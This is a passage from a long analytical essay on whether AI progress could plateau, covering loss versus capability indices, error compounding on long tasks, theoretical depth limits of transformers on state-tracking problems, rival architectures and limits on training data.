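Among the seven models, the one with the lower loss has the higher score in 20 of the 21 pairs. The exception is the August model and Opus 5.5, where the August model scores slightly lower. The modest version predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weaker support than it looks, because newer models tend to have both better pretraining and better post-training. Almost anything that improved steadily during 2026 would correlate with the index.

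A high loss doesn't prove that a model is weak, either. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan gives more practical examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, which can raise the loss without weakening the finished model.

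Larsen and colleagues also find it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, capability could keep improving without any further fall in loss. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it depends on how much reinforcement learning can improve a fixed base model.

### Speeding up at different times

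If ability depended mainly on the loss, the two should speed up together, but at OpenAI they didn't. Epoch AI found that the best public ECI score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, but by 14 a year once reasoning models arrived in September 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist splits the trend by company and finds that OpenAI's models account for the acceleration in 2024. Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. The blogger suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times.

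OpenAI's index score began rising faster while its loss was nearly flat. In 2026 the loss fell sharply, but METR's researchers see no matching change in the trend of the ECI or METR's own capability index, as Techkoll reports.

METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example in a long chain of thought. Both indices let a model use these tokens freely, so a model that uses them better can score higher with the same loss. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of these tokens before 2026 and more from pretraining since, with the total pace staying about the same. METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

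The index might also understate recent gains if the S-curves it assumes have the wrong shape. This is hard to check for the most capable models, because few benchmarks still leave them room to improve. Either way, a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in index points. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 while loss fell by 0.002, and 27 points between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra while loss fell by 0.141.

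### Abilities that appear suddenly

Researchers have argued for years about why a smooth fall in loss can come with sudden jumps in ability. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² training FLOP, and then the score jumped. On several tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already improving at model sizes where accuracy was still no better than chance.

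A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
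| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady progress in the left column appears in the right column as a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a smooth climb. They also found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

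Their reply explains many of the jumps, but the abilities are still sudden in practice, because a phone number with one wrong digit is useless and a proof with one false step is invalid. To predict when a model will get whole answers right on a task, a forecaster needs its accuracy per token on that task, which the average loss over a large body of text doesn't provide. Partial-credit scores for OpenAI's earlier models on the open mathematics problems would show whether the ability at 0.76 had built up gradually.

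### Predicting task accuracy from compute

Forecasters long used two stages, predicting the loss from compute and then accuracy from the loss. Any error in the predicted loss carries over into the accuracy, where a steep curve can magnify it. Krajewski and colleagues left out the loss in December 2025 and fitted accuracy directly, with a formula of the form

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α.

For example, suppose a model gets 50% of a benchmark right and α is 0.30, so that each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln(accuracy). Over three such increases, −ln(accuracy) falls from 0.69 to 0.35, 0.17 and 0.09, and accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84% and 92%. The gains in accuracy shrink even though the formula holds perfectly.

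In their tests, this direct method extrapolated better than the two-stage one. They also extended the formula to cover different ratios of tokens to parameters and repeated attempts at the same question. Their models had up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens, so no run used more than about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest of Magic's runs used almost 30 times that much.

This is good evidence for the modest version of the premise at that scale. With one recipe, more compute lowers the loss and raises accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, and the rise in accuracy can be forecast. The results don't cover what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. They also don't cover tasks on which small models never succeed, because fitting a curve requires some successes.

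### Small errors over long tasks

Most valuable work takes many steps, and errors accumulate over them. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. It has an even chance of finishing when

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

At 99% per step this gives about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 693. On a short benchmark, the improvement would be only 0.9 percentage points, even though the model can now do tasks ten times as long. For small error rates, each halving of the error rate doubles the length. Gains on short tests can therefore shrink while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing exponentially.

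The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it can also complete about 693 steps. Learning to check its work would then help as much as a tenfold drop in errors, and might not change the loss at all.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own, so it could fail only by carrying out the steps badly. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

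But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, rather than staying constant as the formula assumes, and the growing length of the text only partly explained the drop. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the history, models made more new mistakes, apparently because they continued the pattern of errors in front of them. Larger models were no better at resisting this, but models that reasoned before each answer largely resisted it. Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in one turn, with GPT-5 completing more than 1,000 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. The experiment therefore supports compounding, but it also shows that size alone doesn't deliver all the benefits of compounding. The task was also very simple, with every step alike, whereas the steps in real projects vary widely in difficulty.

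Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi are much more pessimistic in *The wall confronting large language models* (2025). They argue that the exponents in the scaling laws are so small that making language models reliable enough for science would take an unreasonable amount of resources. If errors shrink with an exponent of 0.1, cutting them tenfold takes 10¹⁰ times as much of whatever is being scaled. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 for compute, it takes 10²⁰ times as much.

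The argument is weakest where it infers errors from loss. Those exponents describe the whole loss, most of which may be unpredictability that no model could remove. Using the published Chinchilla constants, which separate out this irreducible part, cutting the remaining loss tenfold takes about 870 times the parameters and 3,700 times the data, or roughly 3 million times the compute. That is still a huge increase, but far below 10²⁰. Mistakes on a particular task can also fall faster or slower than the average loss. A model's arithmetic mistakes, for example, have little to do with how well it guesses surnames.

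Time horizons show how much faster reliability has improved in practice. The horizon, as Kwa and colleagues define it, rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to an estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of 180. Even the bottom of the confidence interval, 5 hours, is 75 times GPT-4's figure. If every minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, that risk fell by the same factor as the horizon grew. At an exponent of 0.05, a 75-fold reduction would have needed more than 10³⁷ times the compute, far more than anyone used. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

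The assumption of constant risk is only roughly right. If it held, a system's horizon at 80% reliability would be about a third of its horizon at 50%, which is not far from what METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the assumption fits GPT-5 badly, because GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks of a given length and always failed on others. Some failures that look random happen because the model can't do a specific thing, and reducing random errors wouldn't fix them.

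Coveney and Succi's argument is stronger against pretraining alone, since OpenAI's models became much more reliable during years when their loss barely changed. Science and engineering also often need success rates far above 50%. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, a system that completes 12-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes.

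## Limits of the transformer architecture itself

If a model always fails at some kind of task, the cause may be its training or its design. Greater scale may fix a weakness in training, but not one in the design. Theorists have proved that the transformer design has limits. However, most of the proofs cover a single pass through the network, and a model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for every token.

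### A fixed number of steps

A transformer with 100 layers updates each position 100 times before it predicts the next token. Within a layer it updates all positions at once, so a result computed at one position in layer 7 can't influence another position until layer 8. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations can build on one another. A longer text or a wider network adds calculations that run in parallel, so neither lengthens this chain. In a recurrent network, by contrast, the chain grows with the length of the text.

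Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Computer scientists define this class using circuits, which are networks of gates that each take in 0s and 1s and output a single 0 or 1. In a TC⁰ circuit, each gate counts the 1s among its inputs and compares the count with a threshold. For example, a gate that checks for at most three 1s outputs 0 when it receives 110011, which has four. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The depth, which is the longest path from input to output, must stay the same for every input length.

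TC⁰ includes multiplication and division of long numbers, so the theorem doesn't explain why language models have trouble with long multiplication.

Merrill and Sabharwal's main assumption is that the number of bits in each value grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which for a million tokens means a small multiple of 20 bits. Real models mostly use 16 or 32. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything computable assumed infinite precision. The assumption is not a serious weakness, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond what is practical.

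The theorem is also limited to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, and it does not cover models that read their own output.

### Five people changing rooms

The standard example of a task that seems to need more depth is tracking a series of swaps. Five people start in five rooms, and in each line of a text, two of them change places.

| | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dia | Eve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
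| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ana and Ben swap | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben and Cal swap | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ana and Eve swap | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Cal and Dia swap | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each pair swaps isn't enough. If Ben and Cal had swapped before Ana and Ben did, Ana would be in room 3 after two swaps instead of room 2.

The obvious method takes one step per swap. A faster method works out the net effect of each neighbouring pair of swaps in parallel, then combines those results in pairs, repeating until one result remains. This takes 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. The task is therefore in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

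David Barrington proved in 1989 that the five-person task is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a constant-depth threshold circuit for it would yield one for every problem in the class. With four or fewer people, the task breaks down into simpler counting problems that constant depth can handle, but with five it doesn't. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) notes that deciding whether two points in a maze are connected is at least as hard as the five-person task.

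If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, no transformer of fixed depth can track room swaps without error in series of every length. But the depth required grows very slowly as the series gets longer. If each round of pairing took four layers, a 100-layer model could manage 25 rounds, enough for about 33 million swaps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that logarithmic depth is enough for a broad family of tasks, including this one. The fixed-depth limit therefore doesn't rule out any series of practical length, and a model that loses track after a few swaps must be failing for some other reason.

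### An unproved assumption

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis) listed the question as open on November 10, 2026.

That could change quickly, because AI systems have been rapidly settling problems in this field. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on October 6. In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) took some comfort that they did not include the field's greatest problems, such as whether P equals NP. Later that month, Aaronson reported that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another assumption that researchers had routinely built on. Most complexity theorists expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, but their expectation is weaker evidence than it was before October.

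Proofs that some tasks need large circuits may also be advancing. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that a paper by an OpenAI model appears to prove that the number of gates needed to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the list, but independent specialists have yet to confirm this. Separating the two classes would require showing that constant-depth threshold circuits fail at a task in NC¹ even when their size can grow as any fixed power of the input's length.

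If the classes turned out to be equal, the argument that transformers can't do room swaps would fail, but no transformer would get better at them, because TC⁰ is only an upper bound on what transformers can compute. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) points out that transformers with fixed precision can't do everything in TC⁰.

Some limits can be proved without relying on a conjecture. Antonelli and colleagues note that TC⁰ is known to be smaller than the counting hierarchy, a class that includes problems such as counting all the solutions of a large logic puzzle. At least one problem in that hierarchy is therefore impossible for a transformer to solve in a single pass. But the hierarchy's hardest problems are thought to be beyond ordinary computers too, so they are not a reason to replace transformers.

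Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou give a more ordinary example in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). It involves composition, where the answer to one lookup determines the next. To name the father of Ana's mother, a model has to find Ana's mother and then look up that woman's father. A single attention layer computes its queries before the mother has been identified, so it can't select her father and would have to pass on the complete list of fathers to always answer correctly. For 1,000 people, that list contains about 1,000 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 10,000 bits. If the layer has 8 attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism working in parallel) and each passes on 64 numbers of 16 bits, it can carry only about 8,200 bits, so it must get some questions wrong.

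A second layer removes this difficulty, because the first layer can find the mother and the second can find her father. Later in 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu extended the argument to any fixed number of layers. For each depth, there is a longer chain of lookups that the model can't complete unless its width grows as a power of the input's length. The result doesn't assume any unproved separation between complexity classes. It also doesn't rule out models that are wide enough for the inputs they receive.

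### Writing the steps down

A model avoids the depth limit by writing out intermediate steps. Each token it writes becomes input to the first layer, so a 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform about 100,000 dependent layer updates in sequence instead of 100. In the room problem, it can write the five positions after each swap, so it only has to apply one swap at a time to the last line it wrote.

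*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how the number of steps affects what a transformer can compute. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow room swaps through a series of any length. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that also grows as a fixed power of the input's length. Nearly every algorithm people would call practical runs in polynomial time.

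Writing out every step of an algorithm can take a transformer a very long time. An algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a billion of them for an input of length 1,000. At one token per step and 100 tokens a second, a transformer would take almost four months to write them out, while an ordinary processor needs about a second. The text would also be far longer than today's models can process at once. Adding more chips can't shorten the wait much, since each token depends on the ones before it.

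Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, measured how many reasoning tokens models use to track room swaps, with five documents at each length. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved all five 1,000-swap documents by reasoning. It used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. That is about 30 tokens per swap at each length, as one would expect if the model works through the swaps one at a time. GPT-6.1 Sol also solved all five 1,000-swap documents, with a median of 15,534 tokens.

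Other models did much worse. Of the ten that Lee tested on 1,000 swaps, three solved all five documents and four solved none. Three of those four placed fewer people correctly than they would have by always answering "nobody moved". Lee then asked models only to list who had swapped in each line, and used a short program to apply the swaps. All seven models tested this way at every length solved every document. For Sonnet 5.5, the median time on 1,000 swaps fell from 136 seconds to 10 and the cost from 33 cents to 15. For a task like this, access to a program matters much more than the choice of architecture.

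### Problems that can't be split up

Yuxi Liu and colleagues argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) that some problems are inherently serial. Each step needs the result of the one before, so adding parallel hardware cannot replace the steps. Their examples come from mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making. Machine learning has advanced mainly by doing more calculation in parallel, but they think progress on serial problems will also require longer chains of calculation.

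This claim is about how to allocate compute, and it is compatible with transformers that keep improving. A chain of thought is serial computation, so a developer who lengthens it is already doing what the claim recommends. Liu and colleagues also argue that diffusion models can't solve inherently serial problems, even though they refine a whole output over many rounds. If so, the difficulty isn't unique to transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal had already speculated in 2022 that any architecture that is equally easy to run in parallel would face similar limits.

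The hypothesis matters more if many useful tasks contain long chains of steps with no shortcut. Simulating colliding balls exactly may require computing every collision in order, but an engineer often wants only an average, which may be much easier to compute. We can't learn from worst-case theorems how common each situation is.

Missing information also sets a ceiling for every architecture. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. If there are 10 bits of uncertainty about the output and the prompt resolves 7, the ceiling is 0.7 for any architecture. A developer can raise it by supplying the missing facts, for example through a search tool. When correctness is partly a matter of taste, extra context can't raise the ceiling all the way to 1. In Majumdar's comparison of benchmarks, scores on most writing tests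 had levelled off well below the maximum, while the mathematics scores that had levelled off were near 100%. Someone who saw only the writing scores could easily mistake a limit of the task for a limit of the architecture.

### What a transformer can do and what it learns

A theorem that a transformer can perform a task shows only that suitable parameters exist. Training has to reach them through small adjustments, using a limited set of examples, and it often reaches other parameters instead. In earlier experiments on tracking tasks, transformers learned shortcuts that worked at the lengths used in training but failed at longer ones.

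Lee reports that when the language model Qwen3.8-27B had to combine two rearrangements of five objects without visible reasoning, it was right 3 times in 100. It usually copied the second rearrangement as its answer. Theorems about depth can't explain this failure, because combining two rearrangements requires very little depth. When the same model wrote out its steps, it was right 96 times in 100. It was right every time on 8, 16 and 32 rearrangements, but with 256 it got the whole sequence right in only one of four attempts. Long chains of thought are possible in theory, but in practice the model has to copy and update the positions hundreds of times without an error.

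*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares theory with practice more systematically. It sorts tracking tasks into four levels, each with a counterpart in programming, and introduces StateBench, a benchmark with up to 64,000 changes to track.

| What happens to a variable | Example | Can an idealised transformer follow it at any length? | Leading models on StateBench |
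| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is set once | x = 4 | Yes | Do well |
| It is overwritten | x = 4, later x = 2 | Yes, if precision grows with length | Do well |
| It changes based on its own value | x = x + 3 | Yes, if precision grows with length | Get much worse as the series grows |
| It trades values with another | x and y swap | No, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ | Get much worse as the series grows, falling almost to zero |

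The leading models had trouble at the third level, which transformers can handle in theory. Transformers trained from scratch on the benchmark's own data fell further short of the theory, in ways that expressivity theorems would not have predicted. They failed at the first level on series longer than those in training, and at the fourth they couldn't learn the task even at the training lengths.

Researchers also haven't agreed on which idealised transformer best represents real ones. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* treats each theory as a prediction about which tasks are easy and which are hard, and the predictions conflict. For example, some idealised transformers can't tell whether a string contains more 1s than 0s because they attend only to the best-matching positions, while others can do so easily because they can average over many positions. Anyone who cites a theorem as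 a limit on ChatGPT therefore has to show that its assumptions fit the model and that a finite input is long enough for the limit to matter.

### Recurrent layers and swaps

Recurrence doesn't always remove this limit. State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, read a text by updating a memory of fixed size. Their designers restricted the form of the update so that many steps can run in parallel, which makes training fast. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that this restriction puts the models in TC⁰ too, so in theory they are no better than transformers at following room swaps.

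Another recurrent design, Gated DeltaNet, shows how small the difference can be. Leaving out the new information that each token adds, it updates its memory by multiplying it by

I − β × k × kᵀ,

where I leaves the memory unchanged, k is a direction of length 1 that the network chooses for each token, and β sets how strongly it acts. Suppose two memory slots hold the values a and b, and k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2, the update turns (a, b) into (b, a), which is exactly a swap. With β = 1, it turns both values into their average, and the information about who was where is gone. Many versions of the design limit β to 1. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* explains that versions allowing values up to 2 can, in theory, handle all four levels in the table, including swaps among any fixed number of objects.

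These updates can still be combined in pairs, like the swaps themselves, so training needn't run one token at a time. The tradeoff between parallel training and serial power is therefore milder than Merrill and Sabharwal feared. In the experiments on the first three levels, models with recurrent layers handled much longer series than they had seen in training, but they had only limited success on the fourth level.

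Recurrence doesn't guarantee good results in a finished system, either. Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3-Ultra both mix recurrent layers with attention, and both failed on all five of Lee's 1,000-swap documents when they had to rely on reasoning. Nemotron reached its 32,768-token limit on every one without giving an answer.

A fixed-size memory will also eventually run out of room. If a network reads a phone book before being asked for a particular number, it has to store every entry, while attention can look back at the text after the request. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) found that pure state-space models fell behind transformers on tasks that required copying from the text. A hybrid with a few attention layers largely closed the gap.

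### How LSTMs fell behind

Measuring how quickly loss falls with compute requires experiments that compare different designs at increasing scale, because impossibility proofs don't cover it. A better design may save the same percentage of compute at every scale, or it may have a larger scaling exponent, in which case its advantage grows with scale.

A larger scaling exponent is easy to confuse with a fixed gain in small experiments. Suppose two designs have the same loss floor and starting loss, but one has an exponent 10% larger. After a tenfold increase in compute, the other design needs 10^0.1 ≈ 1.26 times as much compute to match it. After a millionfold increase, it needs about four times as much. Researchers who test only a tenfold range could easily mistake the 26% difference for a fixed gain, or miss it.

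The transformer itself brought the clearest change in the scaling exponent. Its main predecessor was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a text about as well as transformers did, but their predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context, while transformers' predictions kept improving throughout the text. The transformers' lead in average loss therefore grew with model size.

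*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) shows how much architecture matters to training efficiency. An earlier estimate credited better algorithms with making training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for a factor of less than 10, and adding published estimates for other innovations kept the total below 100. They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several scales and found different scaling exponents. Extrapolating this difference to large training runs let them explain a factor of 6,930, most of it from the move to transformers.

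The LSTM architecture held back scaling even though LSTMs kept improving as they grew. Their disadvantage became clear only by comparison with a better design. Today's transformer could have a similar disadvantage that its own scaling curve doesn't show. The size of the estimated gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers is less certain, because it depends on extrapolating small experiments to budgets at which nobody would now train an LSTM.

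### Today's rivals

Most newer rivals seem to offer something closer to a fixed gain in compute efficiency. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* (2025) describes a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. In scaling experiments, the hybrid was about 1.16 times as compute-efficient as a comparable model using only attention. Its larger advantage is that, in use, it needs much less memory to process long texts.

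*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck et al., 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modernised LSTM, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion training tokens. xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute, and its advantage widened as the texts got longer. This is partly because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the text length, while a recurrent network's grows only in proportion to it. The team included developers of xLSTM, so an independent replication would be valuable.

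*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for hybrids. Merrill and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that closely matched the transformer Olmo 3, except that Gated DeltaNet layers replaced those that attend only to nearby text. The hybrid did better on standard tests and scaled more efficiently. They argue that its greater expressive power explains these gains, since a model that can represent more of the patterns in its data should need fewer examples to predict them. If they are right, the theorems about swaps have practical consequences. But the hybrid also stores distant text differently, and lower loss on ordinary prose is only indirect evidence that tracking ability is the reason.

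Changes within the transformer family can matter as much. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Chen and colleagues cite scaling laws that predict this design's advantage will grow with compute. In their own experiments, adding layers during training gave the best exponent, but two other changes also helped. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a standard transformer needed 1.36 times as much compute to match a model that repeated the same layers, with more repeats as training progressed. It needed 1.25 times as much to match a model with a small operation between blocks of layers that rescales the signal and adds back an earlier result.

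All three advantages grew with scale. Repeating layers a fixed number of times did not improve the exponent, so reusing parameters isn't enough. Chen and colleagues think the common factor is usable depth. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total, and as the total grows, later layers change it less and less, until some do almost nothing. A 100-layer model may therefore use far fewer than 100 steps. Depth thus matters in a second way, because a network that wastes layers can fall short of its theoretical limit. Developers can work on this problem without abandoning attention.

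The evidence doesn't yet show whether any current rival has a better exponent at the scale of the largest training runs. The published comparisons use far less compute, and techniques that help small models often lose their advantage in larger ones. The leading laboratories could make the comparison at full scale, but they rarely publish the details of their architectures.

### When a transformer stops being one

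A transformer, strictly defined, is the network that "Attention Is All You Need" described in 2017, and developers have already replaced much of that design. A looser definition covers any network that relies on attention, including mixtures of experts, models that repeat their layers and most hybrids. That definition makes it almost impossible for the transformer to fail, because any successful change becomes part of it.

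Some supposed alternatives to the transformer architecture still use it. V-JEPA 2, a version of LeCun's JEPA, processes video with a transformer. It enabled a robot to move objects the robot had not seen before, according to the publication Transformer.

Whether a model is called a transformer also reveals little about how it scales. Moonshot replaced three quarters of the attention layers, enough to make people question whether the result is still a transformer, and the reported reduction in compute was about 14%. Adding layers partway through training produces an ordinary-looking transformer, but it reduced compute by about 35% at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the saving was still growing.

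## Limits from data, hardware and money

Developers need text, chips and money to train a model. A shortage of any of these would cause an input plateau, even if every scaling curve still held.

### Will the text run out?

The best-known forecast comes from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. In 2022 they expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?*, put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032. The forecast moved later largely because carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models at least as well as books and scientific papers, which greatly increased the amount of text counted as usable.

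The argument needs five premises:

1. The stock of public text is limited to some hundreds of trillions of tokens.
2. It grows slowly.
3. Larger models need more text.
4. Developers keep increasing training compute several times over each year.
5. Nothing can take the place of fresh human text.

The stock of text is finite, but its size depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) puts the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens without duplicates. Counting only existing collections such as Common Crawl gives about 100 trillion, and adding private data gives up to 3,000 trillion. Filtering for quality shrinks these totals. FineWeb, a widely used web collection, kept only about 15% of its raw text, and equally strict filtering would cut 500 trillion tokens to 75 trillion.

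The premise that the supply of text grows slowly looks safe. Epoch AI expects the indexed web to grow by 50% between 2024 and 2030, or about 7% a year. If the optimal amount of training data rises with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues concluded, quadrupling compute each year doubles the text needed each year. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. Five doublings would take that to 480 trillion in 2029, nearly the whole indexed web. A model trained on 500 trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter, would have 25 trillion parameters and take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train.

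Under the published Chinchilla constants, more data could lower such a model's loss by only about 0.03, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the constants.

Text could run short sooner because most leading developers now seem to use mixtures of experts, which need more text at the same compute. The blogger Vladimir Nesov estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) that a model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 would need 4.5 times as much text as exists, and one trained with 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2031 would need 15 times as much. His numbers imply a stock of about 200 trillion tokens. But most of the 2028 shortfall comes from his assumption that a model using a thirtieth of its parameters at a time should train on 240 tokens per active parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would need about 260 trillion tokens, only 1.3 times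 the implied stock.

Images and video might add to the supply of training data. Epoch AI counts roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online. At its central guess of 22 tokens per image or second of video, they would add about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the web's text. It is unclear whether they would teach a model much about reasoning, which is one reason Epoch AI's estimate for data is its most uncertain.

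### Training on the same text again

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with about 400 training runs and models of up to 9 billion parameters. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised their runs with a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

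D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))],

where U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of extra passes after the first.

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh text |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 10 | 7.8 × U |
| 40 | 15.2 × U |
| Unlimited | 16.4 × U |

Training on the same text four times is therefore almost as good as training once on four times as much text. If the need for text doubles every year, four passes postpone the shortage by nearly two years. Forty passes use four times as much compute as ten but are equivalent to only about twice as much new text.

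Nesov's model for 2031 relies on this. Faced with a 15-fold shortfall of text, its developers would train it on all the available text about four times and make it about four times larger than they would if text were plentiful, which keeps the compute the same.

Repeating text can cause overfitting, where a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with a fixed 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With the usual settings, more passes over the data and more parameters eventually made the loss rise. The main fix was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training and makes memorising harder. At the best strength, about 30 times the usual one, the loss kept falling as a power law in model size.

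They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. When they extrapolated to unlimited compute, all their methods combined matched the standard recipe while using 5.17 times less data, even though that recipe already included repeated passes over the text. They also trained a single model, one-eighth the size of the group, to imitate it, and this model kept 83% of the benefit from averaging. If the amount of text used in training doubles every year, a fivefold saving covers more than two years of growth.

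Work from 2026 suggests that developers have to retune weight decay for each model size. According to Chen and colleagues, Lovelace and colleagues found that the penalty from overfitting grows as a power law in model size if weight decay is held fixed. A setting that works for a small model will therefore be too weak for a large one.

Chen and colleagues tried another way to use more compute without giving the model more capacity to memorise. They trained on 100 million tokens for ten passes and ran the signal through the same block of layers up to 12 times. Repeating the block more times reduced overfitting, and the best number of repeats rose with compute. A standard transformer needed 2.2 times as much compute to reach the same loss, even with well-tuned weight decay. Reusing layers a fixed number of times had not improved the scaling exponent when text was plentiful, so a design's value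 can depend on which input is scarce.

The two newer experiments used 100 to 200 million tokens, roughly a hundred thousandth of what a leading model is trained on. Muennighoff and colleagues' result has a firmer basis, so I would bet on about four passes over the data, but I am much less confident in a further fivefold saving.

### Text written by models

Language models can produce unlimited text, but training on it carelessly makes them worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Errors built up and the text became less varied.

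Suppose, for example, that a rare surname occurs once per 1,000 sentences on average, and a model with perfect probabilities writes 1,000 sentences. The chance that the name never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the next model, trained only on those sentences, can't learn it, and neither can any later one. Rare facts, unusual phrasings and minority opinions are lost in the same way.

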